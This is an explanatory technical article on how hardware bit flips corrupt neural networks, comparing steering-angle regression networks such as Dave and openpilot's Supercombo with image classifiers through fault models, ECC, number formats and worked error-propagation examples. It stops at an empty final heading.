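# Hardware faults in neural networks that steer, compared with image classifiers

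## Steering networks, classifiers and hardware faults

A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in these operations until the results fit a set of examples. The chips that run the network sometimes make errors called bit flips, in which a stored or computed binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the digit belongs to a number inside the network, the computation usually still finishes and produces an answer.

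The harm a hardware fault does depends partly on the network's type of output. A classifier scores a fixed set of labels, such as "truck" and "bird", and reports the highest-scoring one, so a moderate error in the scores often doesn't change the result. A regression network outputs a continuous number, such as a steering angle, so an error in that number directly changes the command. Steering networks may therefore be more sensitive to hardware faults than classifiers.

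### From a camera frame to a label or an angle

A camera frame enters the network as a grid of numbers. Most networks in this field are convolutional, which means their early stages, or layers, slide small grids of numbers called kernels across the image. At each position, the hardware multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The total is high where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. The next layer does the same to these totals. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to larger shapes such as the outline of a road.

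The numbers in the kernels are weights. Training sets their values, and the network keeps them in memory and reuses them for every frame. The totals usually pass through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are activations, which the hardware computes again for each input. A wrong weight therefore persists across frames, unlike a wrong activation, which lasts for only one.

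Up to the final layer, a classifier and a regression network can be identical. Write *h* for the list of activations that enters that layer. A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each label *k*:

*z<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>*

and reports the label with the largest *z<sub>k</sub>*. The gap between the winning logit and its nearest rival is the margin. A regression network computes a single value, *y* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and *y* is the answer (some networks put it through one more function first). It has no rivals to beat and so no margin.

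### Dave, Comma.ai and Supercombo

Fault researchers often use the same few driving networks. The simplest is Nvidia's Dave, or DAVE-2 in full. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built it from nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers, and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. It has about 250 thousand parameters and 27 million connections, so an average weight is used in roughly a hundred multiplications per frame. They trained it to minimise the squared difference between its output and the human driver's command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered the test car about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

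The original Dave outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, rather than an angle. This value passes smoothly through zero between a left bend and a right one. The fault literature uses a variant of Dave. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) tested a version that outputs a steering angle in radians, along with a steering model from the company comma.ai that outputs degrees. The angle is evidently that of the steering wheel, since one of the paper's examples has a correct value of 156.58 degrees, far more than a car's front wheels can turn.

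The Comma.ai model dates from the company's early research. With *Learning a Driving Simulator* (2016), comma.ai released 7.25 hours of driving data, with camera frames at 20 per second and the matching steering angles. The steering model is not very accurate even without hardware faults. Chen and colleagues measured an average deviation of 12.6 per frame, apparently in degrees, against 3.2 for their Dave model. If a fault shifts the Comma.ai output by five degrees, that shift is smaller than the model's average error.

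Supercombo is the neural network in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software. Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, while the human driver stays responsible. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the network's outputs as lane geometry, the state of the lead vehicle and the car's own future trajectory. The version described in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) has a convolutional image network and outputs 6,472 numbers. Most of these are continuous quantities, so Supercombo is a regression network, but none of them is a command to the steering rack.

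Separate software produces the commands. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) used a version of openpilot that produces them with two standard control methods. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly works out the best sequence of commands for the next stretch of road. PID control corrects in proportion to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A corrupted trajectory has to pass through both before it affects the car's motion.

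Zhao and colleagues injected their faults into openpilot 0.8.9, so their results describe an older division of labour. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, comma.ai removed the MPC stage entirely for steering, and also for speed in "Experimental" mode; "Chill" mode kept a classical rule for following the car ahead. In *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, the lane-line and lead-car outputs are used only for display, apart from a lead-car fallback. The network has also grown. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) count 352.9 million parameters in the image encoder of Cinque, a recent openpilot model, plus 16.2 million in the part that plans and 12.5 million in the other outputs.

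Nvidia also moved away from networks that output only a steering command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes its later network, PilotNet, which outputs a desired trajectory for a separate control system to follow. Networks of the Dave type, which output the steering command as a single number, now serve more as a research benchmark than as an example of the systems that drive cars on the road.

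### How the bits go wrong

The best-known cause of hardware faults is a particle strike. Neutrons from cosmic radiation constantly reach the ground, and one that hits a chip can release enough charge to change the value held in a memory cell or circuit. Chen and colleagues also list variation between transistors and repeated heating and cooling, and Zhao and colleagues add low-voltage operation, which saves power but narrows the voltage gap between a 0 and a 1. Manufacturing defects and ageing also corrupt values. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues point out that chips have become more susceptible to faults as transistors have shrunk, and that wear and harsh environments speed up the decline. An attacker can also flip bits on purpose with Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly reads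 one row of memory cells so fast that charge leaks in the neighbouring rows.

A transient fault, or soft error, is a one-time disturbance that does no lasting damage to the device. A permanent fault remains in the device. Researchers usually model it as a stuck-at fault, in which a circuit holds a bit at 0 or 1 whatever the program writes there. A stuck-at fault does harm only when the bit should have the opposite value, so it can have no effect on some inputs and corrupt thousands of operations on others.

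The location of the fault matters as much as its duration. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) examines chips built as arrays of small units that each multiply and add. A flip in a latch, which holds a value briefly between two steps of the arithmetic, typically spoils one intermediate result. A flip in an on-chip buffer can spoil several, because the chip keeps values there to reuse them. A flip in main memory (DRAM), where the weights are stored during driving, spoils every frame from then on.

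In this last case, the disturbance is transient and the memory cell still works afterwards, but the wrong weight stays in memory until something reloads or repairs it. The result is called persistent corruption. At Dave's 30 frames per second, a weight corrupted at the start of an hour's drive is used in 108,000 inferences.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory is a good defence against single bit flips. It stores extra check bits with the data, chosen so that an error produces a recognisable pattern.

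A small example has seven bits in positions 1 to 7, with data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in 1, 2 and 4. Check bit 1 makes the number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. Check bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, the next read finds an odd number of ones in the groups of check bits 2 and 4, but still an even number in the group of check bit 1. Adding the numbers of the failing checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, and the memory controller flips that bit back.

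The scheme fails if two bits flip. For example, errors in positions 3 and 6 make checks 1 and 4 fail, which wrongly indicates an error in position 5. An eighth bit, set so that the total number of ones is even, lets the controller distinguish one flip from two. After one flip the total is odd, and the controller corrects the error. After two flips the total is even but some checks fail, so the controller detects the error but cannot correct it. This is the common SECDED code (single error correction, double error detection), and memory modules typically apply it with eight check bits to 64 bits of data. Three flips in one word can look like a single flip, in which case the controller changes a correct bit and reports success.

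Chen and colleagues assume that ECC or simpler parity checks protect the memory, cache and registers, so they inject faults only into the computation, which these codes do not cover. Zhao and colleagues instead flip pairs of bits in the weights, reasoning that SECDED cannot correct them. This is true only if both flips land in the same word, and even then the memory detects the error, so the danger depends on how the system responds.

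### Masked, detected or silent

Many faults are masked, meaning they don't affect the output. The flipped bit may be in a value that is never read again, or ReLU may turn both the correct and the corrupted number into zero. Other faults crash the program, make it hang or trip an error check. These failures are much more serious in a moving car than in a data centre, but the system can at least detect them and hand over control. The remaining faults cause silent data corruption (SDC), which is a wrong output with no crash, alarm or other sign of error.

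Studies differ in what they count as a wrong output. Li and colleagues count a silent data corruption (SDC) when a classifier's top label changes. They also tried stricter and looser criteria, such as the fault-free label dropping out of the top five or the confidence score moving by more than 10%. Esposito and colleagues call a silent corruption "critical" when the predicted label changes and "safe" when only the confidence changes.

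A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class label, and almost any surviving error changes that angle by some amount. The researcher therefore has to choose a tolerance, the largest deviation that still counts as acceptable. Chen and colleagues used tolerances of 15, 30, 60 and 120 degrees. The silent data corruption (SDC) rate is the share of injected faults that cause silent corruption under the chosen rule, and a critical bit is one whose flip causes such corruption for a given input and rule. A steering network's SDC rates at 15 and 120 degrees are thus different measurements, and neither is directly comparable with a classifier's.

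### Silent corruption in service

Data-centre operators have found ordinary processors returning wrong results without signalling an error. Dixit and colleagues at Meta, in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), traced missing files to a processor core that got certain calculations wrong. For example, it computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Hochschild and colleagues at Google, in *Cores that don't count* (2021), reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. That figure covers defective general-purpose processors rather than car computers struck by neutrons, so it does not carry over to vehicles.

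A case from aviation is closer to steering. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operated by JetBlue pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus announced a month later that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive. The computer involved, which drives the elevators and ailerons, runs conventional control software, not a neural network. The incident is evidence that corrupted data can affect a control surface in a certified aircraft, but it does not show how a learned controller would respond.

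### Fault injection

Researchers cannot wait for faults to occur naturally, because the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 tolerates only about ten failures in a billion hours. Instead, they cause faults deliberately, which is called fault injection, and the method they choose determines what they can find.

The easiest way to test the effect of hardware faults is to corrupt numbers in the network's own software. Chen and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in the output of a random operation, up to 5,000 times per network, on ten input images each. This method is fast and works on any network, but they left out memory, the processor's control logic and the network's last layer, and did not count faults that crash the program. Every injected fault had already reached a value in the network, so the SDC rate is a share of those faults, not of all particle strikes.

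A tool can also inject faults closer to the hardware by altering the instructions that the chip executes. Esposito and colleagues used this method to simulate bits stuck at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units of a graphics processor, and compared the results with bit flips in the weights of the same image classifiers. The weight flips never caused a crash, so they missed a failure that register faults caused in up to 47.5% of cases. Critical SDCs made up at most 10% of outcomes with weight flips and up to 31% with instruction-level faults. Some of this gap comes from the difference between the faults, since a stuck register bit can corrupt many values in succession, while a flipped weight bit corrupts one number.

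Simulating the hardware itself gives finer control. Li and colleagues modified a network simulator to follow the layout of a real accelerator design, then injected 3,000 random faults into each type of component. Engineers can also inject faults at a lower level, into the registers and logic gates of the circuit description, but Esposito and colleagues judge it impractical to fully assess a deep network this way. A simulation's accuracy also depends on its model of the chip, and manufacturers rarely publish their models.

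In beam experiments, researchers expose a real chip running the network to neutrons or other particles instead of relying on a fault model. The beam is far denser than natural radiation, so hours of testing can represent years of use. It can strike every exposed part of the chip, including control logic that the software methods skip. But the experimenters see only the output and usually cannot tell which bit flipped, and a beam does not reproduce the effects of ageing or low voltage. The experiments measure the rate of errors per particle, from which engineers can estimate errors per hour of driving. A software campaign cannot produce that rate by itself.

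## How a flipped bit becomes a large error inside the network

A flipped bit can change a number slightly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on which bit flips and on the number format, which determines how much each bit is worth. Later layers shrink, spread or enlarge the error before it reaches the output.

### Flips in three number formats

Fixed point is the simplest format. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), the original account of the accelerator study described above, tested a 32-bit version with one sign bit, 21 bits for the whole-number part and 10 for the fraction. The lowest bit is worth 2<sup>−10</sup>, about 0.001, and the highest whole-number bit is worth 2<sup>20</sup>, about one million. Flipping a bit adds its worth if it was 0 and subtracts it if it was 1, so a single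 flip can turn 0.5 into about 0.501 or into 1,048,576.5. The sign bit counts as −2<sup>21</sup>, so flipping it moves the value by about two million.

Floating point works like scientific notation. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has a sign bit *s*, an 8-bit exponent *e* and a 23-bit fraction *m*, and its value is

(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e*−127</sup> × 1.*m*

Flipping the top exponent bit changes *e* by 128, which multiplies or divides the number by 2<sup>128</sup>, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The format reserves *e* = 255 for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation.

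| Value before the flip | *e* before | *e* after | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | 254 | about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| 1.0 | 127 | 255 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 127 | 255 | NaN |
| 2.0 | 128 | 0 | 0 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and flipping it makes the number enormous. In larger numbers the bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks them to almost zero. Flips in the fraction or sign do much less harm. Flipping the top fraction bit turns 0.5 into 0.75, and flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5. The 16-bit version (FP16) has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768.

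Many embedded chips use 8-bit integers instead. The hardware stores each weight as a whole number *q* and multiplies it by a scale *S* that a group of weights shares. *SANAI* (2026) sets the scale to the group's largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, *S* is 0.005, and the hardware stores a weight of 0.1 as 20. Flipping the lowest bit gives 21, or 0.105. Flipping the sign bit gives −108, or −0.54. A single flip changes *q* by at most 128, so the weight changes by at most about the size of the largest weight in the group.

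This limit does not cover the scale, which is often a floating-point number. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, point out that a corrupted scale multiplies the output of a whole layer. A random flip rarely hits the scale, because a layer has far more weight bits than scale bits. In a layer with 10,000 eight-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, about one random flip in 2,000 lands in the scale or offset.

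The limit also does not cover the sums inside the chip. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated an 8-bit accelerator that adds up its products in 32-bit registers. Faults in these 32-bit registers changed the label in up to about 25% of cases in a small digit-reading network, while faults in the 8-bit registers rarely did. The chip then rescales each sum and clips it to the 8-bit range, so however large the error, the layer's output stays between −128 and 127 steps.

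A physical experiment shows the same difference between floating-point numbers and integers. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers. The pulses corrupted a broadly similar share of bits in each format. The floating-point classifiers lost almost all their accuracy after one fault injection, because corrupted exponents produced NaNs. The 8-bit integer version of one large classifier, VGG-11, still chose the right label about 70% of the time. A NaN weight can also spoil the output of a regression network.

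### How layers pass on an error

Suppose a bit flip adds a deviation to an activation that should be 0.5. Three sums in the next layer use this activation, with weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, so each sum is off by its weight times the deviation. Without a fault, the sums are 1.2, 0.6 and −2.0, and ReLU turns the last one into 0. The output adds half of the first result, half of the second and all of the third, which gives 0.9.

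| Deviation from the flip | The three sums | After ReLU | Output | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2, 0.6, −2.0 | 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 1.3, 0.55, −1.9875 | 1.3, 0.55, 0 | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 4.4, −1.0, −1.6 | 4.4, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 820.4, −409.0, 100.4 | 820.4, 0, 100.4 | 510.6 | 509.7 |

ReLU limits errors in only one direction. After ReLU, the second sum can fall no lower than zero, so it contributes at most 0.3 to the output error, while the first sum can rise without limit. An error in the third sum has no effect until it is large enough to make that sum positive. Bacellar and colleagues derive the same asymmetry mathematically, showing that ReLU passes on a large positive error in full, while functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, limit it.

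If the fault is in a weight, the error in each product is the weight's deviation times the activation, so the fault causes no error when the activation is zero. In a convolutional layer, one wrong weight affects a whole output grid, while a wrong activation affects only the positions where the kernel covers it, up to nine per output grid for a 3 × 3 kernel. In a fully connected layer, a wrong activation affects every output.

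Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block and discards the rest. In a block of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, a fault that raises 0.3 to 0.8 has no effect. If the fault raises it to 5, the output is 5 instead of 1. Average pooling never discards the error but divides it by the number of values in the block.

Li and colleagues found that pooling and ReLU masked 84.36% of faults on average before the last layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, running in FP16. They identified the surviving faults by comparing the numbers at the end of the network bit by bit, without using the label, so the result should also hold for a regression network with similar layers. Only about 5.5% of the faults that reached the end changed the label, and this figure applies only to classifiers.

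Jonckers and colleagues also counted faults that shifted the output numbers without changing the label. In LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, almost 18% of faults in the pooling registers had this effect on the smallest array they tested, and almost none changed the label. In a regression network, faults like these would change the answer, but the researchers did not report by how much.

### Normalisation, residual connections and depth

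Normalisation layers keep activations at a similar scale. AlexNet uses local response normalisation (LRN), which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of that activation and its neighbours. With AlexNet's constants and neighbours near zero, an activation of 100 becomes about 44, one of 1,000 becomes about 31 and one of a million becomes about 1. However, a huge faulty activation also shrinks the correct ones next to it.

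Li and colleagues measured this effect by injecting faults into the first layer and tracking the average distance between the faulty and correct activations. The distance fell sharply after the first LRN layer in AlexNet and in CaffeNet, a close relative, but stayed roughly level in two networks without LRN. Because this distance measures numerical error, a regression network with LRN should benefit too.

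Few newer networks have LRN. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *BinFI* that most use batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies each activation by one constant and adds another. It therefore reduces an error only if the multiplier is smaller than one. In the original Dave, the only normalisation layer acts on the camera image, so it cannot reduce errors that arise in later layers.

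A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so an error in the input reaches the addition even if a ReLU inside the block removes it there. If the error also passes through the block, the errors from the two paths can add up or partly cancel.

Bacellar and colleagues describe the effect of depth with a simple model. Every layer multiplies the error from the previous layer by a gain *λ*, and random flips in its own weights add a squared error *ν*. After *L* layers, the expected squared error is

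*ν*(1 − *λ*<sup>2*L*</sup>) / (1 − *λ*<sup>2</sup>)

For nine layers, this gives about 2.7*ν* with a gain of 0.8, 9*ν* with a gain of 1, where the errors just add up, and about 58*ν* with a gain of 1.2. The layers of a real network have different gains, so the model shows the trend but does not predict the error of a particular network.

### Why a larger fault usually causes a larger error

In the example above, a larger deviation always gives a larger output error. Functions with this property are called monotonic. The BinFI study argues that it holds approximately for most networks, because most of their operations have it. A fixed weight scales a larger deviation into a larger one, and ReLU, pooling and batch normalisation never reverse the order. If *x* and *y* are deviations in the same direction at the same place, and *x* is the larger, then

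|*EP*(*x*)| ≥ |*EP*(*y*)|

where *EP*, the error propagation function, gives the resulting deviation at the output.

The rule can fail when an error takes two routes that later recombine with opposite signs. The study gives the example

*EP*(*x*) = 2 × max(*x* − 1, 0) − max(*x*, 0)

A deviation of 0.5 takes only the second route and changes the output by −0.5. A deviation of 2 takes both routes, and their effects cancel, so the output doesn't change. LRN also breaks the rule, as the figures above show, and so does Swish, an activation function that dips below zero before it rises. Chen and colleagues found that most exceptions involve small deviations, which seldom cause silent data corruption.

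BinFI is a fault-injection tool that uses this regularity to find critical bits. An exhaustive search flips every bit in turn and runs the network each time. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would take more than 276,525 hours for one operation and one image in VGG16, a large image classifier. Most of these runs are unnecessary if the regularity holds. When a flip causes corruption, flips of higher bits in the same direction do too, and when a flip is harmless, so are flips of lower bits. BinFI therefore uses a binary search to find the boundary between harmful and harmless bits.

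Suppose the example network can tolerate an output error of up to 1.0. In the fixed-point format above, the activation 0.5 has 30 zeros and a single one, not counting the sign bit. BinFI tests zeros and ones separately because flipping them moves the value in opposite directions. It starts with the middle zero, which is worth 64, and the output error is far above the tolerance. It then moves down to the bit worth 1/8, which is harmless, and up to the bit worth 4, which causes an error of 1.3. It next tests the bits worth 1 and 2, and both are harmless. The 19 zeros worth 4 or more are therefore critical. With one more test for the single one, BinFI needs six runs, about a fifth of the 31 needed to test every bit individually.

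Chen and colleagues compared BinFI with exhaustive injection on two steering networks and two image classifiers. BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits on average, with about a fifth of the trials that exhaustive injection needed. Random injection with the same number of trials as BinFI found about 19%. Even with as many trials as exhaustive injection, random injection found only about 63%, because it often picked the same bit twice. Across all their tests, 99.63% of the bits that BinFI marked as critical were critical.

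The search works for steering networks because its rule concerns the size of the output error, not the label. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits in Dave and 99.71% in the Comma.ai model. The study did not test smaller tolerances, where the exceptions at small deviations would matter more. On AlexNet with LRN, BinFI found 98.8% of the critical bits, but almost a quarter of the bits it marked as critical were harmless. If only the overall SDC rate is needed, random injection takes less computation and is almost as accurate.

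### How the number format changes SDC rates

Li and colleagues ran the same classifiers in six number formats and injected faults into the latches of the arithmetic units. In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the label in the format with 21 whole-number bits, compared with 0.38% in FP32. A third format, also 32 bits wide, has only 5 whole-number bits and 26 fraction bits, so it cannot hold a number larger than 32. In this format, about 0.03% of faults changed the label, a rate 240 times lower than in the first.

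The difference arises because a bit in the same position represents a value 65,536 times as large in the first fixed-point format as in the second. In CaffeNet, flipping the 30th bit changed the label in 26.65% of cases in the first format and 0.22% in the second. In the floating-point formats, only the high exponent bits were likely to change the label, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. Li and colleagues attribute this to correct values clustering around zero, which means a flip from 0 to 1 moves a value furthest from the correct one.

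In their 2025 retelling, Li and colleagues give the ratio as 260 and call both formats floating-point. But the retelling's list of formats classifies both as fixed-point, and the detailed results in the 2017 paper support a ratio of 240.

These rates count changed labels, so they do not directly carry over to steering networks, but the size of the error each flip introduces does. In the BinFI study, Chen and colleagues used the format with 21 whole-number bits for both steering networks and classifiers, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. But flips cause unusually large errors in that format, which affects the absolute rates, and the same networks would probably have fewer critical bits in a narrower one.

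### The expected error under random flips

Bacellar and colleagues calculate the squared error that random flips should cause on average. Their result involves no labels, so it applies to regression networks directly. Take a sum *y* of inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* times integer weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, each stored in *B* bits, and let every bit flip independently with probability *p*. The expected squared error is

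*p*(1 − *p*) × (4<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/3 × Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*² + *p*² × (Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*(1 + 2*w<sub>i</sub>*))²

The first term sums the random errors of the individual bits. A bit worth 2<sup>*k*</sup> contributes *p*(1 − *p*) × 4<sup>*k*</sup>, and over all *B* bits the powers of four add up to (4<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/3. The second term reflects a systematic error, since flips tend to lower positive weights and raise negative ones. It depends on *p*², so it is tiny when faults are rare. Inputs of zero add nothing to either term, so the error is smaller in layers where ReLU has set many activations to zero.

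Lowering the precision of integer weights does not reduce the expected error once the formula includes the scale, which is the size of one integer step. With the scale that *SANAI* uses, the first term for rare faults is about 1.33*p* times the square of the largest weight for 16 bits, 1.35*p* for 8 bits and 1.73*p* for 4 bits, each multiplied by Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*². Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient. The factor (4<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/3 seems to support them, because it falls from 21,845 for 8 bits to 85 for 4 bits, but it measures error in integer steps, and a 4-bit format needs much larger steps to cover the same range of weights. Integers are safer than floating-point numbers mainly because they have no exponent.

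For floating-point weights, the average is a poor guide to a typical fault. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the square of a weight by 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. Even if only one flip in a billion does this, it outweighs every other flip in the average. The formula also assumes that flips are independent, which suits isolated memory upsets better than a stuck circuit or a burst of neighbouring errors.

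### The original value and the bit's position

The damage from a floating-point bit flip also depends on the value before the flip, and not only for the top exponent bit. For example, flipping exponent bit 27 of an FP32 number, counting from zero, either multiplies or divides the value by 65,536, so 1.9 becomes about 0.00003 but 2.0 becomes 131,072.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to reduce the number of fault injections. For each layer and bit position, the method divides the range of values into intervals in which a flip has a similar numerical effect, then tests more faults in the intervals that are common and hard to predict. On ResNet8, a small image classifier, it needed 34,934 injections instead of the 9,437,184 in an exhaustive test, and its failure rates were within one percentage point of the exhaustive result. The intervals are based only on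 numerical changes, so dividing the values this way would work unchanged for a steering network, but the failure rates count changed labels.

Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, ranked the bit positions in 16 networks by flipping the same bit in every value of a chosen layer and checking whether results stayed within a set quality limit. This is much harsher than a single fault, but it isolates the effect of each position. In all the networks, flips were harmless in the lowest 6 of the 10 fraction bits in FP16 and the lowest 15 of the 23 in FP32. Flips did more damage in higher fraction bits and were catastrophic in the exponent. Permanent faults followed the same order. An exponent bit stuck at 1 inflated values, while one stuck at 0 was usually harmless.

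The type of damage also mattered more than the amount of noise. When Mubarik and colleagues compared bit flips with random noise of the same variance in an image generator, the flips were 28 to 40 decibels worse. A network that tolerates noisy values may therefore still fail after a bit flip.

Their ranking includes image generators, whose outputs are continuous pixel values rather than labels. The four image generators tolerated flips in only the lowest 6 to 8 bits in FP16, while the five image classifiers tolerated them in the lowest 10 to 14. This fits the claim that continuous outputs are more sensitive, but it is weak evidence for steering. The limit was a drop of 5 decibels in image quality for the generators and one percentage point of accuracy for the classifiers. An image generator also runs its network many times on its own results, so errors can build up across runs, while Dave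 uses a single pass.

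## Why the same internal error can spare a label and ruin a steering angle

A classifier's last step compares its logits, which can remove an error that reaches the end of the network, but a steering network has no such step.

### The two failure conditions

Suppose a fault adds an error *e<sub>k</sub>* to the logit of each label *k*, and let *c* be the label that wins without the fault. A rival *j* overtakes it if *z<sub>j</sub>* + *e<sub>j</sub>* is larger than *z<sub>c</sub>* + *e<sub>c</sub>*, which is the same as

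*e<sub>j</sub>* − *e<sub>c</sub>* > *z<sub>c</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>*

The left side is how much the rival gains on the winner, and the right side is the gap between them. The margin is the smallest such gap, so the label can change only if some rival gains more than the margin.

A regression network has one error, *e*, and fails if it exceeds the tolerance *T* in either direction:

|*e*| > *T*

Suppose a classifier has logits of 8 for "truck", 5 for "car" and 1 for "bird", so its margin is 3. Suppose also that a steering network's correct output is 10 degrees, with a tolerance of 3 degrees. The table shows how an error of 4 affects each.

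| Error | Output with the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| truck +4 | 12, 5, 1 | truck (correct) |
| truck −4 | 4, 5, 1 | car (wrong) |
| car +4 | 8, 9, 1 | car (wrong) |
| car −4 | 8, 1, 1 | truck (correct) |
| bird +4 | 8, 5, 5 | truck (correct) |
| bird −4 | 8, 5, −3 | truck (correct) |
| all three +4 | 12, 9, 5 | truck (correct) |
| angle +4 | 14 degrees | outside the tolerance |
| angle −4 | 6 degrees | outside the tolerance |

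The error is larger than both the margin and the tolerance, yet only two of the six possible errors in a single logit change the label, while both possible errors in the angle count as failures. With an error of 8, "bird" can also win, so three of the six change the label. The other three raise the winner or lower a rival, so they never change the label, however large the error.

Chen and colleagues' BinFI study describes the same asymmetry in a much simpler classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored image. A fault that makes that stored image seem even more similar, or another one seem less similar, does not change the label.

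Training also tends to widen a classifier's margin, because the usual training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the label is right. With two labels and a margin of *m*, the loss is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3 and about 0.002 at 6. Dave is trained with squared error, which is lowest at a single correct value, so its training doesn't build up a similar margin. Whoever decides how far off the car may steer sets the tolerance.

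The margin differs from image to image, though. If the top two logits for a distant, blurred sign are 5.1 and 5.0, an error of 0.2 can change its label.

*TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) compares the two kinds of network using an output deviation of 30. In a classifier this is harmless as long as the label stays the same, while in the Comma.ai steering model it counts as silent corruption at a threshold of 15 or 30 degrees. The example is correct, but 30 degrees and 30 logit units are not the same amount of error. A fairer test is to inject the same error into both networks and see which output fails first.

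### One corrupted feature

A fault in an earlier layer usually changes all the logits. Suppose it adds a deviation *d* to one activation entering the final layer. Each logit then changes by *d* times its weight for that activation. Let the weights be 0.6 for "truck", 0.9 for "car" and −0.3 for "bird". Let a steering network with the same earlier layers have a weight of 2 degrees per unit for that activation.

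| Deviation *d* | Logits (truck, car, bird) | Label | Angle | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 5, 1 | truck | 10° | 0° |
| 1 | 8.6, 5.9, 0.7 | truck | 12° | 2° |
| 4 | 10.4, 8.6, −0.2 | truck | 18° | 8° |
| 8 | 12.8, 12.2, −1.4 | truck | 26° | 16° |
| 12 | 15.2, 15.8, −2.6 | car | 34° | 24° |
| 40 | 32, 41, −11 | car | 90° | 80° |

Most of the error goes into both logits and cancels out, so "car" gains only 0.3 on "truck" for each unit of deviation. "Truck" starts with a lead of 3, so the label changes only if the deviation exceeds 3/0.3 = 10. The steering angle is a single output, so the error doesn't cancel, and each unit of deviation shifts the angle by 2 degrees. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, the angle fails once the deviation passes 2.5, and with a tolerance of 15 degrees, it fails once the deviation passes 7.5.

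A classifier loses its advantage when the error is very large. Such errors are nearly always positive at this point in the network, because ReLU stops an activation from falling below zero. As the error *d* grows, the original logits eventually stop affecting the label, which becomes the class with the largest weight for the corrupted activation. With a thousand labels and an activation unrelated to the image, the chance that this is the correct class is one in a thousand. The chance is higher if the activation was already high before the fault, since it then probably supports the correct label.

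The gap therefore depends on the tolerance, and in this example a loose enough tolerance reverses it. If the tolerance is 30 degrees, the angle stays within tolerance for any deviation up to 15, while the label changes at a deviation just above 10.

The gap is easier to judge in fixed-point bits, each worth twice as much as the one below it. At a tolerance of 5 degrees, flips worth 4 and 8 push the steering angle out of tolerance but leave the label unchanged. At 15 degrees, only the flip worth 8 does this. At 30 degrees, both networks fail only when the flip is worth 16 or more. At 60 degrees, the flip worth 16 changes the label but leaves the angle within tolerance.

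By the same reasoning, doubling the tolerance should make about one more bit harmless in each value, or roughly 3% of a 32-bit number. Raising the tolerance from 5 to 60 degrees should therefore lower the share of critical bits by about 11 percentage points. In the BinFI tests, the share fell by 12 points in Dave and 14 in the Comma.ai model, close to this crude estimate.

The rest of the argument is a derivation with made-up weights. It predicts that steering networks do worst relative to classifiers when errors are moderate and tolerances are tight. Experiments are needed to determine how often real faults produce moderate errors.

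### What counts as a wrong angle

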